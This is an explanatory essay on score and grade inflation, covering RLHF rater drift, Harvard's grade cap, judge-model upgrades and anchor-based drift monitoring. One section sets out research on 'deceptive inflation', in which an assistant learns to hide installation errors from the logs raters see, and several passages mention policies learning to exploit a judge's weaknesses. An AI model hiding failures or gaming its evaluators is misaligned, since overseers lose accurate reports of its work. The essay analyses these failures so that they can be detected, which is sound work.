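Suppose two answers are equally good but one is shorter. Rested raters choose each of them half the time. Tired raters treat brevity as worth one extra point, so they choose the shorter answer 73% of the time. If a third of the labels come from tired raters, the shorter answer wins 58% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it 0.31 points higher. More labels from the same mix of raters would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it. If the mix later shifts towards tired raters, the gap grows and the score becomes more debased, even though raters are no more generous than before.

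In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that long periods of stressful annotation may shift raters' preferences, for example towards answers that offer immediate and strong emotional validation. Errors that differ randomly between raters tend to average out, but raters under the same working conditions may all shift in the same direction. They include a plan for testing this hypothesis but present no data. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less from comparing ordinary answers.

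Other biases that persist when raters compare answers are better supported. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a preference for longer answers, and for fluent answers even when they are wrong. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research by Sharma and colleagues, who analysed existing preference data and found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match their own views.

User votes and single ratings have no built-in protection against raters becoming more generous. If users become more generous between March and September, the share of thumbs up rises even if the model stays the same. A developer can partly avoid this by randomly assigning users to the old and new models during the same month. Any general rise in generosity then affects both models, although the difference between them may still shrink if nearly everyone votes thumbs up.

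An AI judge has no reason to fear a complaint, but its scores can become more lenient without the social pressure that Filippas and colleagues describe. This can happen when the developer replaces the judge, as Zhang and Yang found, or when the policy learns to write answers that the judge overrates, as in Zhou's experiments.

### Drift and inconsistency in preference data

No published study seems to have tracked whether paid preference raters become more lenient over time. One reason is that the data rarely allow it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that the most widely used preference datasets lack repeated items or records of when raters gave their ratings. Without these, researchers can't distinguish a change in the raters from a change in the answers they rate.

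*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, shows how hard the two are to separate. Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, with annotators recording which answer they preferred and how much better it was. In later batches, they rated the two answers as nearly equal much more often, and rated one as significantly better less often. Meta attributes this to repeatedly replacing the model that wrote the answers with a better one, so that annotators increasingly had to choose between two good answers.

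This is plausible, but annotators might also have become less attentive or more cautious about expressing strong preferences. Meta was also hiring more annotators and collecting longer conversations at the time, which could have affected the results. Having the later annotators rejudge some of the early pairs would have helped settle the question. A comparison does not record how good either answer is, so a larger share of near-ties would not mean that standards had fallen.

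Other kinds of annotation provide more direct evidence of drift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses data from people who each labelled 200 images. Their average accuracy was 94.9%, but 18 annotators' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. These annotators made more mistakes, which is different from becoming more lenient. When annotators compare two answers, such mistakes would add noise to the preferences, and would also bias them if tired annotators tended to make the same mistakes.

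*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes a better design for detecting changes in standards. Two annotators marked whether they found certain phrases in research papers annoying. The phrases appeared in random order, and 80 were repeated without warning. One annotator found 5.6% of phrases in recent papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. However, this annotator gave the same label to 67 of the 80 repeated phrases, and only two of the other 13 changed from not annoying to annoying, so the repeats do not confirm that standards had shifted. Because the order was random, any such shift would affect different groups of papers about equally, so comparisons between groups are safer than the absolute rates.

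People's ratings can be inconsistent even without any trend. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers on a scale up to 100. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person, and in 20% of these pairs the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

They also studied PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of pairs. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

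The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. PluriHarms concludes that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness. Alternatively, inconsistent raters may often answer more or less at random. Random answers on this scale average about 50, so these raters would look permissive if most of the prompts deserved more than 50.

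The average score can change when the mix of raters changes, even if no rater's standards do. If a developer hired more people like the inconsistent half, the average harm rating would fall and the model would appear safer.

### When raters cannot see what happened

Raters can also give inflated scores without changing their standards if they do not see everything the model did. ChatGPT users, for example, can vote on an answer without seeing the web pages the model read. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when developers train a model on such feedback.

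In one example, an assistant installs software, and the rater sees only the log. The assistant can keep error messages out of the log. Suppose the installation works half the time. A working installation is worth 7 points, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6, because the user does not know there is a problem. The policy with the highest true value is to leave errors visible, which averages 1 point, compared with 0.5 for hiding them.

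When the log doesn't mention the installation, the rater has to guess whether the assistant tried and hid a failure or never tried, which would be worth 0. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, such a log appears to be worth −0.6. Hiding errors then appears to average 3.2 points and the open policy 1, so training favours hiding errors. With these numbers, training would favour the open policy only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

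Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They define the overestimation error of an outcome as the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it does not. A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the truly best policy, it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the rater. In the example, the policy that hides errors has an average overestimation error of 2.7 points, and the open one has an average of zero.

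The word "deceptive" does not imply intent. In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, says the definition deliberately ignores what goes on inside the model. Trial and error is enough to produce the behaviour. He compares it to a child who has to clean the house and sweeps the debris under the couch.

A model may also go to unnecessary lengths to show that it is doing good work, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. Emmons gives the example of a child who keeps carrying a broom through the living room so that the parents, who are trying to watch television, can see that cleaning is under way. The parents get a more accurate view of the child's work, but they would rather not be interrupted. Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, a policy that looks best to raters without truly being best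 must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

Deceptive inflation differs from reputation inflation in what the rater knows. An employer who gives 5 stars for poor work knows it was poor and may admit this in private. A rater who sees only the log believes the rating is accurate, so a private rating would be just as wrong as a public one. Clearer labels on the scale would not help either. The rater needs to see more of what happened or become more suspicious of logs that show no problems.

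Deceptive inflation in this example is a form of debasement under the definitions used for proxy drift, because the hidden failure is worse than the visible one but gets a higher score. Comparing two logs does not cancel the error, because the error affects only the log with something missing.

Lang and colleagues also used small simulated examples to test a possible remedy, a learning algorithm that accounts for what the rater can see and believes. It found the best policy in three of four cases where standard training had missed it. However, the method requires the developer to know exactly what raters believe when they see a given log, which is unrealistic for complex tasks. In the fourth case, even that knowledge was not enough, because a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had switched off the error messages. The developer therefore could not tell from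 the ratings how much the rater would have minded their removal.

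## Grade inflation, score ceilings and grading on a curve

Unlike prices, grades have a maximum. After years of price inflation, a good meal can still cost more than a bad one, but if grades keep inflating, they become compressed, and good and excellent work end up with the same top grade. Many scores in AI training also have a maximum, such as 1 for a correct answer or 5 on a five-point scale.

### Two decades of A's at Harvard

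A's, the highest grade at Harvard College, made up 24% of all grades there in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025, according to *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* (Claybaugh, 2025). The chance that two randomly picked grades were both A's therefore rose from about 6% in 2005 to 36% in 2025. The increase was even faster in philosophy courses, where 30% of students got A's in 2015-16 and 66% did a decade later, according to *I Voted for the Cap on A's* (Rinard, 2026).

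A student needed an average of 3.989 out of 4 to graduate from Harvard with highest honours in 2025. The university's Subcommittee on Grading notes in *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026) that eligibility now depends on the fifth decimal place, and that such small differences reflect chance more than performance.

Better work could explain some of the rise. Students reported spending 6.3 hours per course outside class in spring 2025, up from 5.55 ten years earlier. But nearly all the faculty Claybaugh surveyed were seriously concerned about grading and thought grades no longer matched the quality of the work. In autumn 2025, when Claybaugh's report urged stricter grading, the share of A's fell to 53.4% (Bilger, 2026). Students are unlikely to have become that much worse in a year, so at least some of the earlier A's probably depended on lenient standards.

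About half of the faculty surveyed said they could not give the grades students had earned. They compete for enrolment and worry that strict grading will lead to poor course evaluations, although grades are a weak predictor of those evaluations in Harvard's data.

### Why a school might inflate its grades

*A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* (Chan, Li and Suen, 2005) explains how schools can inflate grades even when employers know they do it. In the model, a school knows how good its students are. Employers see how many A's it gives but not how many students deserve them, so they can't tell whether a year with many A's reflects strong students or lenient grading. They pay students what they expect someone with that grade to be worth. The school wants its students to earn well but cares more about the good students, perhaps because successful graduates donate more.

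Suppose a school has 100 students, of whom 60 are good in a strong year and 30 in an ordinary year, and one year in three is strong. A good student is worth $80,000 to an employer and a mediocre one $40,000, and the school gives good students' wages three times the weight of mediocre students' wages. In an ordinary year, the school can honestly give 30 A's, or it can give 60 and pretend the year was strong.

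In equilibrium, this school inflates its grades in half of the ordinary years. Over three typical years, it gives 60 A's twice, once honestly and once by inflating. The A students are worth $80,000 each in the honest year and $60,000 on average in the inflated one, so employers who see 60 A's offer $70,000. Inflating costs each of the 30 good students $10,000, which the school counts as $900,000. It gains each of 30 mediocre students $30,000, which is also $900,000, so the school is indifferent between inflating and grading honestly. If it inflated less often, employers would trust its A's more, and inflating would become worthwhile.

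The general formula for the probability of inflating in an ordinary year is

$$p^* = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{\phi_F}{\phi_U}\cdot\frac{1}{R-1}$$

or 1 if this comes to more than 1. Here $\pi$ is the chance of a strong year, $\phi_F$ and $\phi_U$ are the shares of good students in strong and ordinary years, and $R$ is the extra weight on good students, which is 3 in the example. A school that often has strong years inflates more because its excuse is more believable. Chan and colleagues suggest that this may be why people complain most about elite schools.

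Employers are right on average, but the school would be better off if it could commit to honest grading. Its good students earn $10,000 less than they are worth in strong years, and inflating grades in ordinary years brings no net gain. Chan and colleagues compare this to Kydland and Prescott's result about monetary policy. A central bank that can choose inflation each year has an incentive to surprise people with it, but people come to expect this, so the country gets inflation without the benefit of surprise.

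This model explains why grades are exaggerated, but not why they rise year after year. To explain the rise, Chan and colleagues add a second school. If the quality of students at the two schools is related, employers use each school's grades to interpret the other's. When one school inflates its grades more, the other can more easily do the same, so a single change can set off a series of increases.

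Yang and Yip (2003), in *An Economic Theory of Grade Inflation*, describe a free-rider problem. A university that gives good grades to weak students lowers the average quality of everyone with good grades, but ignores that effect. In the model by Chan and colleagues, by contrast, the school devalues its own A's and would inflate grades even if it were the only school. According to an article on VoxEU, inflation may have a benefit, because the freedom to grade strategically can also encourage schools to improve their teaching.

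### Which premises apply to AI

The signalling theory applies only if the grader benefits when someone else overestimates the work. A judge used in training does not benefit this way, but a developer that publishes scores for its own models might.

| Premise | Judge scoring answers in training | Developer publishing its own scores |
|---|---|---|
| The grader gains from impressing whoever reads the grade | No | Yes, if the scores attract customers |
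| The reader can't tell good work from lenient grading | Often true | Often true, unless outsiders repeat the tests |
| The reader allows for exaggeration | No, the update uses the scores as they are | Probably, at least in part |
| Inflated grades devalue the grader's honest ones | No | Possibly, if customers stop trusting scores for later models |

In training, the developer both chooses the judge and relies on its scores, so an inflated score misleads the developer itself. Inflation is therefore more likely to come from the causes already described, such as a new judge or a policy that learns what the judge overrates.

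Published scores fit Chan and colleagues' model more closely. Applying it to them is conjecture, but Chan and colleagues extend it to auditors, stock analysts and audio magazines that depend on advertising from the makers of the equipment they review. They also suggest that departments inflate grades less when others can easily detect undeserved ones, as in physics. By the same reasoning, a developer would have less room to exaggerate its AI model's ability to solve mathematics problems than its ability to give good advice.

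### When every answer gets the same score

Scores can reach the ceiling even when nobody has an incentive to exaggerate. If a policy solves a problem in 95% of its attempts, there is a 66% chance that eight independent attempts will all be correct. When all eight are correct, the policy learns as little from them as it would from eight failures. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the chance of eight correct answers is less than 1%.

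In Agnihotri and Kapoor's main experiment, 57% of the groups of eight answers were either all correct or all wrong. They note that their judges gave the policy almost no usable signal in these groups. The judges' scores could still differ slightly, but the training method did not divide by their standard deviation, so these differences had little effect.

The all-wrong groups are at the floor of the scale, so they don't reflect inflation. The all-correct groups are at the ceiling, as inflated grades are, but their answers were correct. The problems were too easy for the policy. Some Harvard students described a similar situation to Claybaugh, saying they could have aced certain final exams on the first day of class. Before training, the policy failed all eight attempts on 823 of the 5,584 problems, or about 15%. If that share stayed roughly the same, most of the 57% were all-correct groups.

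Partial credit can restore a signal when every answer is wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested this on problems that the policy usually failed. A correct answer got 1 point, and a wrong one got up to half a point, depending on how much of the solution came before the first error. A judge estimated where that error was. To check these estimates, the researchers had the policy finish its failed solutions from just before and just after the step the judge identified. The policy succeeded 13.3% of the time when it started before the step and 6.9% when it started after it. Randomly chosen steps produced no such drop.

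Every answer was wrong in between 42% and 51% of the groups in this run, so partial credit gave the policy many more groups to learn from. But the policy scored 75.7% on the test problems with partial credit and 75.3% with the answer key alone, a difference that chance could easily explain. A finer scale therefore does not guarantee that the policy learns much more.

Partial credit cannot help when every answer is correct. The developer then needs harder problems, or a judge that scores excellent correct solutions above ordinary ones.

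### A video judge that likes almost everything

A judge can also compress scores when the work differs in quality. In *RewardVerse*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts video input, to rate 240 AI-generated videos from 1 to 5. Its average rating was 4.75, which was 1.10 points above the human average, and the standard deviation was only 0.20. Across 240 pairs of videos, it gave the two videos different scores in only 58 pairs.

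This is leniency and compression, but not score inflation, because the judge's standards had not changed over time. The judge agreed with people on 93% of the 58 pairs it scored differently, but if a coin toss settled each tie, it would agree with them on about 60% of all pairs.

The model's written ratings left out useful information. Before writing a rating, a language model assigns a probability to each possible number. Tang and colleagues used these probabilities to calculate an average rating, so a video with a 70% chance of a 5 and a 30% chance of a 4 would get 4.7. These averages separated 239 of the 240 pairs and agreed with people on 79.5% of them, though they were still half a point too high.

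Scores can spread out more without becoming more informative. Giving the model a rubric and averaging its probabilities in the same way increased the standard deviation from 0.26 to 0.47, but agreement on the pairs fell slightly, to 75.4%. The drop is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that the extra spread helped to rank the videos.

Tang and colleagues got better results by training the model both to write a rubric for each request and to match the differences between human ratings. The excess over the human average fell from 0.61 to 0.16 points. The scores also became more spread out, with the standard deviation rising from 0.46 to 1.33, and agreed more closely with human ratings, with the correlation rising from 0.24 to 0.51.

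Model judges can also be harsher than humans. On a larger set of about 1,000 videos, Gemini-3.1-Pro gave ratings 0.4 points below the human average without a rubric and 0.58 below with one. The rubric still improved its correlation with human ratings from 0.49 to 0.59, so a judge can become harsher and more informative at the same time.

### Harvard's cap

In May 2026 Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 to limit A's, as Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes* reports. From autumn 2027, a teacher may give A's to at most 20% of a class plus four students, which allows 7 A's in a class of 15 and 24 in a class of 100. Because of the extra four, the overall share of A's should fall to about a third of letter grades rather than 20%. The cap doesn't apply to A-minuses, and courses can opt out by grading only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Harvard will reassess the cap after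 three years, according to CBS News' *Harvard faculty votes to limit number of A's awarded*.

The grading committee mainly argues that teachers face a collective-action problem. A teacher who gives fewer A's than colleagues do may lose students, so appeals for restraint achieve little. A rule that applies to everyone removes this disadvantage.

Chan and colleagues give another reason for a fixed share of A's. A school cannot easily prove that it grades honestly, because outsiders don't know how many students deserve an A, but they can check the share by counting the A's. The drawback is that a fixed share does not adjust to how many students deserve an A. If the school in the example always gave 30 A's, 30 good students would get B's in every strong year.

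Whether the fixed share is still worthwhile depends on how much the school would otherwise inflate grades. The table applies the model to the example, with two different weights on good students' wages. The figures are the school's average payoff per student in thousands of dollars and are comparable only within a row.

| Weight on good students | Honest grading | Inflated grading | Always 30 A's |
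|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 114 | 113 |
| 2 | 88 | 83 | 85 |

With a weight of 3, the school inflates in half of the ordinary years, and a fixed share of A's is slightly worse for the school. With a weight of 2, it inflates in every ordinary year, and the fixed share is better. Harvard's rule is more flexible because it sets only a maximum, but it still limits A's in an unusually strong class.

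Earlier limits on grades did not last. Princeton set a target for A-range grades in 2004 and dropped it in 2014. Also in 2004, Wellesley began requiring the average grade in most courses to be no higher than a B+. The Harvard committee points out that a limit on the average lets a teacher give an extra A by lowering another student's grade. Harvard's cap avoids this, but it doesn't limit A-minuses, so grades could bunch up again at that level.

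For internal honours, Harvard will replace the grade average with students' average percentile rank in their courses. If 20 students in a class of 100 get an A and the rest get an A-minus, an A-minus puts a student at about the 40th percentile. If 70 get an A, it puts them at about the 15th. The committee also considered measuring how many standard deviations each student was above or below the course average, which is the calculation used in group-relative scoring. It chose percentiles because they are easier to understand and produce almost the same ranking.

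### Answers on a curve

Group-relative scoring is a stricter curve than Harvard's cap. In a group of two answers, the better one gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether their scores are 0.2 and 0.3 or 0.8 and 0.9.

In *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026), the editorial board of Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, argues that a common standard for grades does not require a common distribution. Its example is the university orchestra, whose members have already passed a demanding audition. Under a grade cap, an excellent player may miss out on an A only because the others are excellent too.

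The committee answers that an A is supposed to mark "extraordinary distinction", which is relative by definition. If all students improved, the standard for an A should rise with them. Mastery is absolute, and every student who achieves it can still get an A-minus.

In training, grading on a curve makes sense for deciding how to change the policy. An answer that scores 0.3 is better than one that scores 0.2, so making the better answer more likely is an improvement even if both are poor. A good answer in an excellent group may get a negative number, but this doesn't hurt anyone's career, as a low grade can hurt a student's. The collective-action argument for a curve is weaker here because a single developer sets the standard for every answer, so protection against a lenient judge is a better reason to use one.

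The critics' objection matters more when the developer has to decide whether an answer is good enough to use. Suppose a user asks about combining two medicines, and all eight answers are dangerous. Training reinforces the least dangerous one, although the developer would prefer the model to decline. The comparison can teach the model to decline only if one of the eight answers declines and the judge scores that answer higher than the others. A curve can't show whether the model meets a safety standard, so the developer has to check the answers against that standard separately.

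Curves can also cause debasement if they force graders to find differences. In The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to 'Nudge'* (2026), Peter Simpson, who teaches physical theatre, describes giving more weight to written assignments and "mechanical" criteria. He also grades attendance and punctuality, and worries about having to give the best performer a B while someone less creative satisfies the rubric. The grades would spread out, but some better performers would rank below worse ones. Dividing by the standard deviation carries a related risk when answers differ only by noise.

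In standard group-relative training, one policy writes all the answers separately, so one answer can't make another worse. Sabotage is a common worry when students are graded on a curve, and *Fewer A's Shouldn't Mean Fewer Friends* (Yu, 2026) describes their fears that classmates will feed each other wrong answers to problem sets.

Rinard, a philosophy professor who voted for the cap, plans to combine an absolute standard with a relative one. Written exams will decide whether a student gets a grade in the A range, and everyone who meets the standard can get one. Difficult multiple-choice exams will then separate the A's from the A-minuses. Students can therefore help each other prepare for the written exams without lowering their own grades on them.

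Agnihotri and Kapoor use a partial-credit reward with a similar structure. Answers that match the answer key get 1 point, and wrong answers get at most half a point. The judge's estimate only differentiates between wrong answers, so even a badly misjudged one can't score above a correct answer.

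## Changing the judge and checking it against fixed examples

Grading on a curve cancels out a judge's leniency within a group of answers, but developers also compare scores across months and apply fixed pass marks, both of which require the judge to stay the same. If a developer replaces the model behind a judge but keeps the old instructions and scale, the same score can come to mean something different, much as a penny can be made lighter and still be called a penny. When a judge runs on another company's servers, that company may replace the model without the developer noticing.

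### Three upgrades

Zhang and Yang tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. They assembled 348 machine learning research proposals, derived from conference submissions, with human reviewers' ratings and lists of verified defects. Forty-eight of the proposals served as anchors (12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary). The judges were three pairs of models with downloadable weights, so nobody could change them during the study. Each pair scored the same texts with the same instructions, and the researchers fixed their analysis before each stage of scoring.

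The shifts in the table are measured in standard deviations. Separation is the gap between the average scores of the clean and flawed anchors, relative to the spread of scores. A higher number means the judge tells them apart better.

| Upgrade | Shift on anchors | Shift on wider pool | Separation | Change in top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 37% |
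| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 to 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 59% |

Qwen's scores rose by roughly half a point on both the anchors and the wider pool, so the rise is mostly score inflation. Gemma scored the anchors lower than before, but its shift on the wider pool was small enough to be chance.

The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score, although its average alone suggests leniency. Its comments were specific to each proposal, so it had evidently read them. When asked only to list defects, it found slightly more in flawed anchors than in clean ones (8.75 against 8.0), which the previous version had not done. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning restored part of the spread in scores, and the scores did not collapse on a set of code reviews.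 A developer therefore has to test a judge with the instructions and the kind of work it will actually get.

The last column of the table overstates the effect of the upgrades, because a judge does not always give a proposal the same score. When the old Mistral judge scored the pool again, 38% of its own top 30% changed. Zhang and Yang estimate that replacing the judge added 12 percentage points to this noise for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Their totals also differ from the table's, at about 34% for Mistral and 52% for Gemma. For Mistral, at most 7% of proposals could score above the common value, so tie-breaking decided more than three quarters of the new top 30%.

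A newer model might score differently because it knows more. To check, Zhang and Yang gave the older and newer versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal. The gap in scores between versions narrowed by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance. Lists of irrelevant facts narrowed it at least as much.

### What recalibration can repair

A developer who wants to keep an old pass mark can try to convert old scores to the new scale. Zhang and Yang fitted a straight line to 24 anchors and applied it to the other proposals. This failed for both Qwen and Gemma. The old Gemma judge had given every anchor a score between 6 and 8, a range too narrow to determine the slope. The fitted line was new = 2.5 × old − 11.67, which would turn an old score of 4 into −1.67.

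Fitting the line to a better sample, 40 proposals drawn at random from the wider pool, typically corrected about three quarters of the shift in Qwen's average score. It did little to correct the scores of individual proposals. Even a line fitted to the whole pool only reduced the standard deviation of the differences between versions from 1.14 points to 1.06. Much of the remaining variation was probably noise, since the differences on a second scoring correlated only weakly with those on the first.

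Gemma's differences were much more stable and depended on the proposal's quality. The new version scored the weakest third of proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than the old one did, and the strongest third 0.43 higher. Adding 0.11 to every new score would restore the old average but leave the weak proposals 0.69 below their old scores and the strong ones 0.54 above theirs.

This pattern alone does not prove that the order changed, because a judge that only stretched its scale would also lower weak proposals' scores and raise strong ones', and a conversion that preserves order could undo that. But the best straight-line conversion removed almost none of the differences, and the ranking changed far more than when the same version scored twice. No conversion can undo a change of order, though the developer may not want the old scores back, because the new Gemma agreed best with the human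 reviewers.

Zhang and Yang therefore propose an audit of about 200 judge calls on anchors before a developer starts using a new judge. The developer first rejects the judge if its scores have collapsed, for example because more than half are identical. If the ranking has changed by more than rescoring noise, the developer rescores the old work or keeps the old judge. If the new judge passes both checks but would still change more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions, the developer recalibrates it.

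In one test, upgrading the judge from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 made it stricter, and the audit recommended recalibration. On the wider pool, the two versions disagreed on 33% of accept-or-reject decisions, and a score conversion fitted to the anchors cut this to 19%. The conversion could not change which proposals ranked in the top 30%, because it was increasing and so preserved their order.

### Twelve graders, one set of essays

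Developers often choose a judge by how well its scores correlate with human ones. Correlation ignores leniency, because adding 100 points to every score doesn't change the correlation. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how much this matters. Twelve language models each scored 977 practice essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The essays were for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam.

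The models' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points. Llama 3.3, the most lenient, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest, averaged 189 points below them. On a second collection of essays, in English, two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the scale on average, while the models differed by 15 to 33%.

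All five version changes in the study moved the scores by more than chance would explain. Changing from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered them by 133 points, or 13% of the scale, although the previous Sonnet upgrade had raised them by 45. The largest increase was 125 points, between two versions of Amazon's Nova Lite. Meta's Llama 4 gave scores 71 points lower than Llama 3.3 did, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave scores 19 points lower than Opus 4.5 did. If a school changed from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 halfway through a year, its pupils' writing would appear to get worse by three quarters of a standard deviation.

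Scoring 100 essays with both versions removes this false decline on average, though any single calibration can still be off by about 13 points either way. Calibration against human scores worked less well for individual essays. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays had a passing human score but failed under the first version of Nova Lite. Correcting the model's average with 100 human-scored essays reduced this to 10%, but 16% then passed despite a failing human score. Sunkavalli concludes that even a calibrated judge should not make pass-or-fail decisions alone. Averaging several scores from a strict judge doesn't solve this, because the result is steadier but still too strict.

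A much smaller set of essays is often enough to notice a change. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions of the judge detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The fifth, between the Opus versions, needed about 100 essays. When the judge changes, the scores of individual essays move by different amounts, with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points depending on the pair of models. The average change over 20 essays therefore has a standard error of at least 10 points, which is too large to reliably detect a shift of 19 points. With 100 essays, the standard error can fall below 5.

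A constant correction also assumes that a judge is equally strict with weak and strong work. On the Brazilian essays, the models averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest. Part of this is a statistical artefact, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that the human marked too harshly. A second marker would tend to score them higher, whatever their standard.

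To avoid this, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by one human rater's scores and compared the models' scores with the other rater's. The pattern persisted in two of the four sets of essays, disappeared in one and reversed in the other. Where it persisted, raising every score by the same amount would still give strong writers too few points and weak ones too many.

Halfway through the study, the platform cut off Sunkavalli's access to one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4. Developers can't score new anchors with a hosted judge after losing access to it, so they need to save its anchor scores in advance.

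### How a price index works

Statisticians use the fixed basket of a price index much as a developer uses anchors. Suppose a household buys 10 loaves at £2 and 4 chickens at £5, for a total of £40. A year later a loaf costs £2.20 and a chicken £7, so the same basket costs £50. The index divides the new cost by the old one:

$$I = \frac{\sum_i p_i^{\text{new}}\, q_i^{\text{old}}}{\sum_i p_i^{\text{old}}\, q_i^{\text{old}}} = \frac{50}{40} = 1.25$$

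Here $p_i$ is the price of good $i$ and $q_i$ the quantity in the basket. By this measure, prices have risen by 25%.

The next step is to adjust for quality. If the new chickens are 25% bigger, paying £7 for one is equivalent to paying £5.60 for a chicken of the old size. The basket then costs £44.40, so the rise is only 11%. Size is easier to adjust for than the improvements in a new telephone.

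Substitution is another difficulty. Because chicken has become relatively expensive, the household may now buy 15 loaves and only 2 chickens. If the chickens have not changed size, that basket would have cost £40 at the old prices and costs £47 at the new ones, a rise of 17.5% rather than 25%. A fixed basket therefore tends to overstate how much more people need to spend to live as well as before. Statisticians update the basket from time to time and link the old and new series by pricing both baskets in the same period.

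An anchor set serves the same purpose for a judge as a fixed basket of goods does for a price index. The developer subtracts the old judge's score for each anchor from the new judge's score and averages the differences. Subtraction works better than division because a score usually has no natural zero.

Quality adjustment is easier for anchors than for goods, because a stored answer never improves. But when a developer has to replace an anchor, they need to adjust for the difference in quality between the old answer and the new one. If the current judge gives the old anchor a 5 and its replacement a 7, the two-point difference comes from the answers, and the developer can subtract it from the replacement's later scores to continue the series. Statisticians use the same method to link two baskets of goods. It works only if the judge scores both anchors before the developer changes the judge.

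A policy in training substitutes towards the kinds of answers whose scores have risen, whereas shoppers substitute away from goods whose prices have risen. If a new judge scores answers with headings more generously, the policy will write more headings while the anchors stay the same. Inflation measured on the anchors will then be lower than the inflation in the live scores.

### The model or the judge?

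Li's test detects a change in the judge by rescoring the anchors, since only such a change can move their scores. To run the test continuously, the developer mixes anchors into the judge's normal work, for example by having it rescore one anchor for every five live answers.

The labels never change, so they cancel out when the developer calculates how far the judge's average has moved. They still show whether the judge has moved closer to human opinion or further from it, and they make the comparison less noisy when each rescoring uses a randomly drawn anchor.

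The developer then needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. A common one is to run a significance test at the 5% level after every new score. With so many tests, some will come out positive by chance, and in Li's simulations this procedure raised a false alarm in 75% of the score streams in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with £1 and bets on each rescored anchor that the judge has become stricter. After $n$ anchors, the gambler's wealth is

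$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 + \lambda_i\,(\tilde q_0 - \tilde g_i)\big)$$

where $\tilde g_i$ is the gap between the judge's score and the human label, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its average before monitoring began is $\tilde q_0$, and $\lambda_i$ is the stake, which may depend only on earlier results. If the judge has not changed, the game is fair, and the chance of ever turning £1 into £100 is at most 1%. With five scoring criteria and two directions for each, there are ten such bets. An alarm at £100 therefore keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

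A similar process monitors the live scores for a decline. If only one alarm goes off, that alarm shows what changed. If both go off, the rule is to attribute the change to the judge if the anchor alarm came first or came within a set number of items after the live-score alarm.

Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, scores rose by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one rescoring per five items, the method detected the change in all 60 streams of assistant answers and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. With 50 anchors and one rescoring per twenty items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 streams of each type.

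This was not a hard test of attribution, because the live monitor detects only falling scores and the new judge was more generous. Li therefore also gave the old judge stricter instructions, which lowered the live scores and could make a healthy model look worse. With a window of 300 items, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 streams of assistant answers and in all 120 streams of summaries. In half of these streams the model had also deteriorated, and Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict, so a developer who gets that verdict still has to check the model.

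A change in the judge also has to show up in the anchor scores before it shows up in the live scores. In a simulation with a stricter judge and the smaller, less frequent set of anchors, the live alarm usually went off first, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the model in 48 of 60 streams. To catch score inflation, a developer would also have to add a live alarm for rising scores.

### What is left after subtracting

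Suppose live scores rise from 6.2 to 7.0 between March and September, while the average score of the anchors rises from 6.0 to 6.5. A change in the judge seems to account for 0.5 of the 0.8-point rise, which leaves 0.3 to explain. The answers may have improved, the September prompts may have been easier, or the policy may have learned to exploit an old weakness of the judge. In Zhou's experiments, only checking new answers against the correct solutions revealed such a weakness.

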